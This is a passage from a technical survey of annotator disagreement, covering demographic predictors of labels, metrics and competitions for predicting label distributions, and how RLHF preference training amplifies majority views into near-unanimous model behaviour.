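Some methods need less personal information. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts ratings without linking them to individual annotators, and finds that survey answers about people's online preferences are a useful and less intrusive substitute for many demographic questions. This approach would protect annotators better, but it would give up the individual rating histories that produced most of jury learning's gain in accuracy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which models 5,002 annotators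 from Kumar and colleagues' survey, points out that having many annotators improves privacy only if the system combines their predictions effectively. Showing users only the jury's verdict and the spread of scores would do this, but users would lose the juror-by-juror explanations.

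## Do group identities predict how people label?

A jury seat reserved for a group represents that group only to the extent that its members label alike. If Black annotators agree with one another no more than they agree with everyone else, reserving seats for them does not change the jury's verdicts.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed a direct measure of this, the group association index:

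index = agreement within the group / agreement between its members and everyone else

If women agree with one another at 0.24 and with other annotators at 0.20, the index for women is 0.24 / 0.20, or 1.2. An index of 1 means that membership makes no difference. An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another, so the group probably contains opposing views. To test whether a result could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the annotators' demographic profiles many times and counted how often the random groups produced agreement as extreme as the real groups did. They found groups with significantly different perspectives in two datasets, one on chatbot safety and one on offensive posts.

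### The ecological fallacy

Even a high index describes the group, not any particular member. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average.

Suppose that annotators rate a large set of comments for toxicity from 0 to 100. Their personal averages follow a bell curve centred on 56 in group A and on 50 in group B, with a standard deviation of 20 in both. Then 38 percent of group B are stricter than the average member of group A. If you pick one person from each group at random, the one from A is stricter only 58 percent of the time. With groups of equal size, each group's average is 3 points from the overall average, so membership explains this share of the variation between people:

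3² / (3² + 20²) = 9 / 409 = 0.022

Guessing 53 for everyone gives a typical error of 20.2 points. Guessing each person's group average reduces it to 20.0.

The difference between the groups is still real. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, so a 6-point gap would be unmistakable. With 24 in each, the standard error is 5.8 points, and a study could easily miss the gap. Recruiting more people makes the difference in averages easier to detect without making any one person easier to predict.

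### Where groups differ

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American crowdworkers to rate how offensive 15 posts were: five anti-Black, five in African American English and five containing swearing. The workers then answered questions about their identities and beliefs. The table shows how their answers related to their average ratings of the anti-Black posts. In the table, r is a correlation, and d is the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The last column gives the share of variation between people that each trait explains, calculated from r or d.

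| Annotator's trait | Association with finding anti-Black posts offensive | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for free offensive speech | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Altruism | r = 0.38 | 14% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Women compared with men | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
| Black compared with White | d = 0.30 | 1% |

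Black annotators gave these posts an average rating of 3.85 out of 5, and White annotators gave them 3.59. In standard deviations, this difference is as large as the one between groups A and B. Race explains even less of the variation than group membership does in that example, because only 13 percent of the annotators were Black.

The correlation with racist beliefs arises partly because people seldom take offence at opinions they share. The scale measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts asserted that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". The correlation also uses an average over five posts, which is steadier than a single label, so beliefs would predict one label less well. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, people with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive, but Sap and colleagues reported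 no significant association with race, gender or politics.

The content of the text matters too. In Sap and colleagues' study, Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, though the researchers had expected White annotators to find them more offensive.

Judgments of chatbots depend on content in a similar way. For the main part of the DICES dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited a balance of ages and racial groups, and kept the ratings of 104 people after removing careless work. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 percent called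 this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) used that conversation as an illustration in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters from the United States and India and found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer other than "safe". But the data included only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined, so the estimate for East Asian women depends on very few people.

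The lack of a clear effect of race is also only weak evidence that the groups agree. Each group had so few people that the study could have missed a gap like the one between A and B. Averaging over all conversations would dilute a difference that appears only when the subject is lynching.

### Do group traits help to predict individuals?

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* tested whether group traits improve a model that already learns from each person's labels. The researchers started with a model that had a separate output for each of 5,002 annotators, who had each provided about 22 toxicity labels. They then inserted a layer for each demographic group between the shared text encoder and these outputs. As a control, they trained the same model with annotators shuffled among the groups, so any benefit from the extra parameters alone would appear there too. The F1 scores for gender were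 as follows.

| Annotators | Individual outputs only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences was significant, and the results for age, education and sexual orientation were no better. Grouping annotators by identity was no more useful for predicting their labels than grouping them at random.

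All three models had access to every annotator's past labels, so the experiment could not show how well group traits predict the labels of an unfamiliar annotator. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model, on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment from 2,614 annotators. The model received either the text alone or the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

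For new texts rated by annotators in the training data, the four traits improved predictions somewhat, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number did not improve them further. For annotators who were not in the training data, the traits barely improved predictions over the text alone.

The traits probably helped with familiar annotators because a combination of four traits can identify one person. In the politeness data, 24 annotators were White women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman of that age and education. Orlikowski and colleagues found that traits improved predictions mainly for annotators with a unique profile, rather than for those who shared a common one. This suggests that the model used the traits as a substitute for the identifying number.

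Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that people with rare profiles might instead have had experiences that affect their labels more strongly, but one person's labels aren't enough to tell whether this is true. A jury seat with a very narrow description has the same problem, since the dataset may contain only one or two people who fit it.

The evidence is mixed. *When the Majority is Wrong* found that demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' ID numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in datasets and model designs may explain the conflicting results. Demographic traits may also be more useful when a comment concerns the annotator's own group. The model by Gupta and colleagues accounts for this, but it predicts the judgments of groups, which is easier than predicting those of each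 member.

Some researchers instruct a language model to answer as a person with a given profile would, without training it to do so. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tried this with 17 models on seven datasets. On the two datasets that recorded annotators' real profiles, adding the profile raised the two best models' accuracy on individual labels by 1 to 4 percentage points, but they still predicted only 32 to 45 percent of the labels correctly. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning altered up to 35 percent of a model's answers.

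For the other five datasets, Beck and colleagues used profiles of annotators who had never seen the texts. Even so, one model's accuracy against the majority label on a toxicity dataset rose from 58 to 64 percent. That gain can't have come from information about the people who labelled the comments, but it may have come from taking a majority vote over several differently worded prompts. The models in this study are now old, but Orlikowski and colleagues also found inconsistent effects when they gave demographic profiles to Llama 3 without fine-tuning it.

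### Are values or past labels better predictors?

Beliefs about race and hate speech were the strongest predictors in the study of anti-Black posts. Xu and Jurgens likewise cite work in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than region or culture did. More general questions about values seem less useful. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. The annotators also answered ten demographic questions and completed questionnaires on values, morality, empathy and related traits.

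Together, these traits explained 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, whereas features of the requests explained 27.3 percent. Experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of higher ratings, and race was not selected for the model. Adding interactions between traits raised the share they explained to 6.9 percent, but that version used 24 predictors for only 100 people, so the increase may partly be specific to these annotators.

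Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between requests, so no annotator trait could have explained a large share of the total. The 2.3 percent is therefore not directly comparable with the 26 percent for racist beliefs, which is a share of the variation between people. The two studies also asked different kinds of question. A belief about racism is directly relevant to an anti-Black post, but a general concern for tradition has little bearing on whether someone will object to a request for medical information.

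Li and colleagues then tested what helps a language model predict an individual's ratings. They gave GPT-4.1 different kinds of information and measured its average error on 50 held-out requests. One kind was a value profile, a plain-language description of what a person seems to care about. A language model writes the profile after reading that person's ratings of other requests.

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average error, in points out of 100 |
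|---|---|
| The request alone | 26.3 |
| Everyone's average ratings of 100 other requests | 25.4 |
| The annotator's value profile | 23.3 |
| The annotator's own ratings of 100 other requests | 19.6 |

The value profile gave less than half the improvement that the ratings themselves did. It can't contain more evidence about the person than the ratings it summarises, but the annotator can read it and object to it, which is hard to do with a list of 100 numbers.

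Li and colleagues did not test the model with demographic traits alone or with only the annotator's average rating. As with jury learning, some of the gain from past ratings may come from knowing how strict the annotator is in general.

### How should a developer choose the seats?

Group differences show up more clearly between juries than between individuals, because averaging cancels much of the variation between jurors. In the example above, a jury of twelve from group A would be stricter than a jury of twelve from group B about 77 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for single members. But replacing one group B juror with a member of group A raises the jury's expected rating by only half a point out of 100, and replacing six raises it by only 3 points. Allocating seats by race or gender will therefore mostly change verdicts on close cases, unless the comment is about the group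 itself.

This favours juries that change with the topic over one fixed quota. It also favours filling each seat from many annotators whose past labels the model was trained on, as jury learning does when the dataset permits. A language model given only a juror's demographic profile is a poor substitute for these annotators.

Choosing jurors by their stated beliefs would have a larger effect than choosing them by group, provided that the questions about beliefs concern the topic being labeled. If the correlation of −0.51 held in the example, annotators in the less racist half of the scale would rate anti-Black posts about 16 points higher than annotators in the other half, compared with a gap of 6 points between groups A and B. But a developer who selects jurors for their beliefs about racism nearly chooses the verdict. Annotators could also learn which answers about their beliefs get them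 work.

A classifier that ignores annotators' beliefs may still match some beliefs better than others. For anti-Black posts, Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with racism ratings from annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with ratings from those who scored low (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

Annotators' past labels are the best predictor of their future ones, but a bad reason to choose them as jurors, because a jury of people who have called most comments toxic will call most comments toxic. Developers can avoid this circularity by choosing jurors on other grounds, such as who a decision affects, and using past labels only to predict how those jurors would vote. Past labels can also show whether a group's members agree with one another more than with outsiders. If they don't, including someone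 from that group may still make the jury more acceptable to users, but the developer shouldn't claim that this juror represents the group's view.

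## How well can language models predict disagreement?

If a test set lists only majority labels, a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split scores no better than one that predicts unanimity. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) therefore argued that researchers, who had begun to preserve disagreement in datasets and models, should also preserve it in evaluation. One approach is to estimate how many people would agree with a model's decision. Another is to compare the model's predicted share for each label with the share of annotators who chose it.

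### Scoring a decision against individuals

A moderation system must remove a comment or leave it up, so even a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split leads to a decision that 40 percent of people reject. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to include those people in the system's score. Counting raw labels would exaggerate the disagreement because some labels are slips, so the method estimates each person's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times.

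The estimate uses annotators who labelled an item twice. If each answer differs from the primary label with probability f, a person's two yes-or-no answers conflict when exactly one of them differs. The rate of self-disagreement is therefore r = 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few people label any one comment twice, so Gordon and colleagues group comments by how divided the annotators are and calculate one f for each group. Let p be the observed share of "toxic" labels and p* the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". Some observed labels come from people who gave their primary label and some from people who slipped:

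p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f, so p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

In one example, six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. Annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time on comments this divisive, so the chance that any one label is a slip (f) is 0.18. Slips pull the shares towards an even split, so removing them raises the toxic share from 0.60 to 0.65 (p*). The last step is to draw about ten labels per comment from the adjusted shares and score the classifier against all of them with any standard measure.

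Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million comments collected by Jigsaw. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. The best published classifier scored 0.95, while a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer scored 0.73 against primary labels. A real classifier's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73 when it was tested against primary labels. It was already about as good as the hypothetical one, so most of what looked like room for improvement was disagreement between people.

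The figure of 0.73 depends on how it is calculated. It would be 0.70 with no correction for slips, and 0.81 if f came from a recommender-style model instead of repeated labels. The imaginary classifier has the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve, but not the highest ROC AUC, though Gordon and colleagues describe its scores as the maximum for both. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher ROC AUC than one that gives only the majority's answer.

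A check of the method used 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, which shows those annotators' usual answers (their primary labels) directly. The correction closed about a third of the gap between the original ROC AUC and the ROC AUC measured against those answers. The differences between tasks are much larger than these uncertainties. Always giving the majority's answer would match 99.7 percent of primary labels for the meanings of ambiguous words and 91.1 percent for CIFAR-10 images, but only 62.6 percent for the credibility of articles.

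### Comparing predicted and actual shares

To test whether a model predicts how annotators split, researchers measure the distance between its predicted shares for each label and the annotators' actual shares. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences over all labels. The Wasserstein distance suits rating scales because it multiplies the share that would have to move by how far it would move along the scale.

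In one item from a sarcasm dataset, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6, and the table compares their ratings with two invented predictions.

| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 6 | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | – | – |
| Prediction A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
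| Prediction B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both predictions put a quarter of the ratings in the wrong place, so their Manhattan distances are equal. Prediction A misplaces those ratings by one point on the scale and prediction B by three, and only the Wasserstein distance reflects this difference.

Earlier evaluations mostly used cross-entropy, the usual loss for soft labels. Its lowest possible value is the entropy of the votes, so scores on different datasets are not comparable, as Leonardelli and colleagues noted after the 2023 competition on learning from disagreement. Cross-entropy can also give a less accurate prediction a better score. If nine of ten annotators call a comment toxic, a prediction of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.470 and a prediction of 0.70 has 0.441, where lower is better, although 0.99 is much closer to the actual share of 0.9. The next competition used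 Manhattan and Wasserstein distances instead (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025).

Manhattan distance can reward a model for ignoring minority views. Suppose 10 percent of people would call a comment toxic, and five people label it. In 59 percent of such samples nobody calls it toxic, so predicting zero gives the lowest expected Manhattan distance. With five annotators, the same is true for any view held by fewer than about 13 percent of people. Cross-entropy and the soft Brier score, which squares the differences, are both lowest on average when the model predicts the true 10 percent. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports all three measures.

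A model can score well on contested items without distinguishing them from other items. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that predicting about 0.5 for every item gives a low Manhattan distance on contested items, because their true shares are also near 0.5. The study therefore also measures whether a model ranks contested items above the rest.

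### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

Three competitions have let researchers compare methods on shared data. The 2021 competition had six datasets, covering both text and images. More than 100 groups downloaded them, but very few submitted predictions, perhaps because the organisers' own systems were too hard to beat. The 2023 competition covered only subjective judgments about text, such as misogyny and hate speech, and 30 teams took part. Predicting single answers well did not guarantee predicting the split among annotators well. On Arabic tweets about women, the two teams with the highest F1, which scores single answers, were joint 14th by cross-entropy, which scores predicted splits.

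In 2025, 15 teams submitted predictions for four datasets.

| Dataset | Judgment | Items | Annotators | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Is this reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 | About 5 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is this reply, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 872 | 4 to 6 |
| Paraphrases | Do two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5? | 500 | 4 | 4 |
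| VariErr NLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction? | 500 | 4 | 1 to 6 |

One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both. DeMeVa (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) came second in both, and twinhter, a smaller BERT-based model, came third. The table compares their errors with those of a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer.

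| Task and dataset | Baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, irony (Manhattan) | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 |
| Distribution, sarcasm (Wasserstein) | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Distribution, paraphrases (Wasserstein) | 3.231 | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 |
| Distribution, VariErr (Manhattan) | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 |
| Individuals, irony (error rate) | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 |
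| Individuals, sarcasm (share of scale) | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 |
| Individuals, paraphrases (share of scale) | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 |
| Individuals, VariErr (error rate) | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL's error in predicting individual annotators was 67 percent below the baseline's on paraphrases and 35 percent below on sarcasm, but only 9 percent below on irony. It was still the only system to beat the baseline on individual irony labels by a statistically significant margin. Its predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by 21 percentage points on average (a Manhattan distance of 0.422). Part of that error is unavoidable because each item has only about five labels.

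The best system varied with the data, which the overall ranking does not show. Twinhter had the lowest error in four of the eight comparisons, all on the datasets with four annotators, where the test sets have only 50 items each. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five annotator models on four datasets and found that the ranking also changed with the measure and that no model was consistently best.

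Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore measured how well systems predict the judgments of annotators they were trained on, as in jury learning, but not how well they would predict those of new annotators.

### Prompting with an annotator's past labels

Both leading systems rely on in-context learning, in which a language model infers what to do from examples in its prompt. Opt-ICL uses the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The prompt describes the task and the annotator's demographics, then lists as many of that person's past labels as fit, from about 16 for irony to 35 for paraphrases. Where annotators explained their labels, the prompt includes the explanations. For example, one annotator gave −1 to two questions about starting work at different firms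 because "The companies are different." The prompt ends with the text to be labelled, and the system reads the probability the model assigns to each possible label.

Sorensen and Choi trained the model in two stages before using it this way. They first fine-tuned it on more than 40 other datasets with varied answers, then on the competition data, and each training example contained labels from only one annotator. This trains the model to infer a person's labelling habits from examples. To predict a distribution, the system averages its predictions for the item's annotators, so it benefits from information about who they were.

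Past labels were essential for predicting individual annotators. When the prompt included only one, the error rose from 0.119 to 0.216 on paraphrases and from 0.156 to 0.185 on sarcasm. Removing demographics made a small difference on irony and no significant difference elsewhere, which is consistent with the evidence on group traits. Training reduced error on the two large datasets. With neither training stage, the model's error rate on irony was 0.336, worse than always answering "not ironic".

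DeMeVa uses GPT-4o without further training and puts ten of the annotator's past labels in the prompt. Ignatev and colleagues tried selecting the past texts most similar to the new one, and selecting texts whose labels matched the annotator's usual mix. Matching the mix reduced the distance on sarcasm from 0.84 to 0.79, but similar texts worked slightly better on irony. Adding the annotators' explanations reduced the distance on paraphrases from 1.25 to 1.12.

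The models reproduced individual annotators' habits well. One paraphrase annotator used the rating 0 far more than the others, and the models also predicted 0 far more for that person, while never predicting it for two annotators who rarely used it. The models were worse at predicting surprising interpretations. In one example, someone reminisces online about coins from the days when a silver rupee was a day's pay, and gets the reply "How old are you?" Most annotators called the reply ironic, but the models often predicted that everyone would label straightforward-looking replies like this one as not ironic.

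### Does training on verifiable answers make predictions worse?

Generating several answers with a language model and picking the best one works for mathematical problems, but *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports that this method failed to predict annotator disagreement in the competition data, although averaging the answers helped.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked whether the training behind reasoning models has a similar problem. That training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which write out long reasoning, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The chat models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first when prompted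 to.

The comparison covered 60 set-ups, with models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and prompts with and without five worked examples. The models either estimated the percentage of annotators who would choose a label or generated ten separate answers. The percentage estimates predicted disagreement better in more than nine out of ten comparisons, so the main results use that method.

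The data came from the Gab Hate Corpus, three emotion tasks from GoEmotions, and HelpSteer2, in which annotators compare chatbot responses. For each of the five tasks, the researchers drew 1,000 random items and a separate 200 contested items, on which a third to half of the annotators were in the minority. On the contested items, the reasoning models won only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. The table gives the average error in the predicted share, in percentage points, over all five tasks and model sizes.

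| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary model, step-by-step reasoning | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Reasoning model | 24.6 | 26.4 |

Reasoning helped the ordinary models, so reasoning itself was not the problem. When given no examples, the reasoning models even did better than ordinary models that answered directly. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely helped. In a sample of 40 items on which the largest models of each type differed, the reasoning model's output usually treated the labelling guidelines as something everyone would apply in the same way, while the ordinary model's output took account of people's different backgrounds.

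The contested items are a weak test, however, because the true share on each is between a third and two thirds. Answering "50 percent" every time would be wrong by at most 17 points, which is less than every average error in the table. One small model, fine-tuned on thousands of human labels, had an error of only 9 points on contested chatbot comparisons. But on the random sample, its predictions had no correlation (0.003) with how divided annotators were, so it was probably predicting values near the middle for every item.

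On the random items, the reasoning models came closer to the annotators' shares in 62 percent of comparisons, and the two types of model did not differ significantly in how well they identified divisive items. The findings are therefore better evidence that reasoning models are overconfident about contested items than that they can't recognise them. For a developer who wants to send divisive comments to human moderators, recognising those comments matters more than avoiding overconfidence about them.

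Neither type of model predicted disagreement well. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for chatbot comparisons. Small models fine-tuned on human labels did better on hate speech (0.55) and on all three emotion tasks, but failed on chatbot comparisons.

Ni and colleagues tested only the DeepSeek-R1 series and its counterparts, so their result may not apply to the much stronger models released since. Even within that series, only the largest model was trained directly on verifiable answers, while the smaller ones learned to imitate its outputs.

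Overconfidence is also easier to correct than a lack of information about what divides people. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the shares of Americans who chose each answer to survey questions. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Making the original model less confident by the same factor on every question, with no other training, lowered the distance to 0.17.

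## What does standard preference training do with disagreement?

A reward model also predicts people's judgments, but most developers use it only to give each response a single score. How disagreement between raters affects the language model then depends on how the developer records the votes, how the reward model turns them into scores, and how hard training pushes the language model towards high scores.

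Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Response A is a long list of things to consider, and response B is a few sentences. Ten raters compare the two, and seven prefer A.

### From votes to a score

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r_A − r_B

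Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If the training file lists all ten votes, the average loss is

L = −0.7 ln σ(g) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(g))

This is the soft-label loss again, and it is lowest when σ(g) is 0.7, which makes the gap g equal to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The two scores preserve the split, because applying σ to the gap between them gives 70 percent.

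If the file lists only the majority's choice, the developer has discarded the split before training begins, and the loss is −ln σ(g). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to language models, reports that many prominent systems have used majority labels this way.

As with toxicity labels, majority voting exaggerates the split across many similar pairs. If 70 percent of raters prefer the long response and five raters judge each pair, about 84 percent of majority labels would favour the long response, and the fitted gap would be 1.64 instead of 0.85.

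### From a score to the chatbot's behaviour

The next stage of RLHF adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. If π is the new model and π₀ the starting model, training maximises

average score under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses and the starting model favours neither. If the new model gives A with probability q, the part of the objective that depends on q is

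q g − β [q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

Setting its slope to zero gives

ln(q / (1 − q)) = g / β

Training therefore divides the score gap by β. With a gap of 0.85 and a β of 0.1, the result is 8.5, which makes the chatbot's odds of giving A (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, although the raters preferred A by only 7 to 3.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves a general version of this result, which also holds for direct preference optimisation. It reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies the formula to other splits.

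| Raters who prefer A | Responses that are A, β = 1 | Responses that are A, β = 0.1 | Responses that are A, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). They stress that this collapse can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly, so better reward modelling alone would not prevent it.

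Setting β to 1 doesn't solve the problem in general either, because the starting model rarely gives A and B equally often. If it gave B nine times as often as A, training with a β of 1 would raise A to only 21 percent of responses, although 70 percent of raters prefer it.

These figures describe the result training would reach if it continued, but developers usually stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early helps, but only partly, because the training target is still lopsided.

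Developers sometimes want a model to favor the majority's choice more strongly than the raters did. If three of the ten raters preferred B only because they missed a factual error in it, the chatbot should almost never give B. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset in which raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons, probably in large part because of random error.

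Always giving the majority's choice, A, can also make sense when the split reflects taste. A chatbot that did this would give 70 percent of people the response they prefer. One that matched the raters' split would do so only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because it would often give people the response the other group prefers. But if the chatbot always gives A, the same 30 percent of people never get the response they prefer.

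Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, with one weight for staying close to the starting model and another for keeping responses varied. A developer can then reduce the magnification without losing the starting model's influence. In their experiments, a compromise between standard training and matching the raters' split worked best, because quality declined as they increased variety further.

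### Which response wins when there are more than two?

With two responses, the reward model gives the majority's choice the higher score, though it differs from the majority in how decisively that response wins. But when there are three or more, the highest-scoring response can differ from the majority's choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons from people with different preferences ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

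The reason is visible in the slope of the loss. For each response y, the slope with respect to its score is zero when

average over z of σ(r_y − r_z) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

where z runs over the other responses. The right side is the Borda count. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y, which is higher for responses with higher scores. The model therefore has to put the responses in the order of their Borda counts.

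Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them b, c, a. Each row of the table shows the percentage of raters who prefer that row's response to each of the others.

| Response | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

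Pooling all the votes makes b the winner, with an average of 70 percent, but a wins if only the majority on each pair counts, because it beats both of the others. Halpern and colleagues identify this second method as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many pairwise contests they win. So a developer who switches from all votes to majority labels changes the voting rule as well as losing information.

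The fitted scores in this example imply that 58 percent of raters prefer b to a, when 60 percent prefer a to b. The unanimous preference for b over c raised b's score, and that same score applies when b is compared with a. With a β of 0.1, a chatbot trained on these scores from a model that favours none of the three gives b about 21 times as often as a.

Without c in the comparisons, the same training would favour a by 58 to 1. Every rater places c immediately below b, so c could be a clumsier wording of b. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble others, but this requires deciding which responses count as similar.

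Whether *b* is the better choice depends on what the developer values. Every rater ranks *b* first or second, while 40 percent rank *a* last. Borda count tends to favour such compromises, and Halpern and colleagues note the standard complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

It can also reward dishonesty. If the 60 percent who favour option a lied and said they preferred c to b, b's average would fall to 40 percent and a would win. Hired raters seldom have a reason to lie, but users who know that a company trains on their votes might.

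Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a more serious problem. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training counts each comparison equally, however much depends on it, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while a few lose information they need to pay for college.

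More comparisons of the same kind can't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always tell from comparisons which response has the greatest average benefit. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split could come from people who hardly care or from two camps with strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

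That only works if the developer knows which votes came from the same person. Without annotator identifiers, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same vote shares, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

### How often do raters' preferences diverge?

These effects would matter little if raters nearly always agreed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured disagreement in two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper counted a difference of at least 2 points between two responses as a significant preference.

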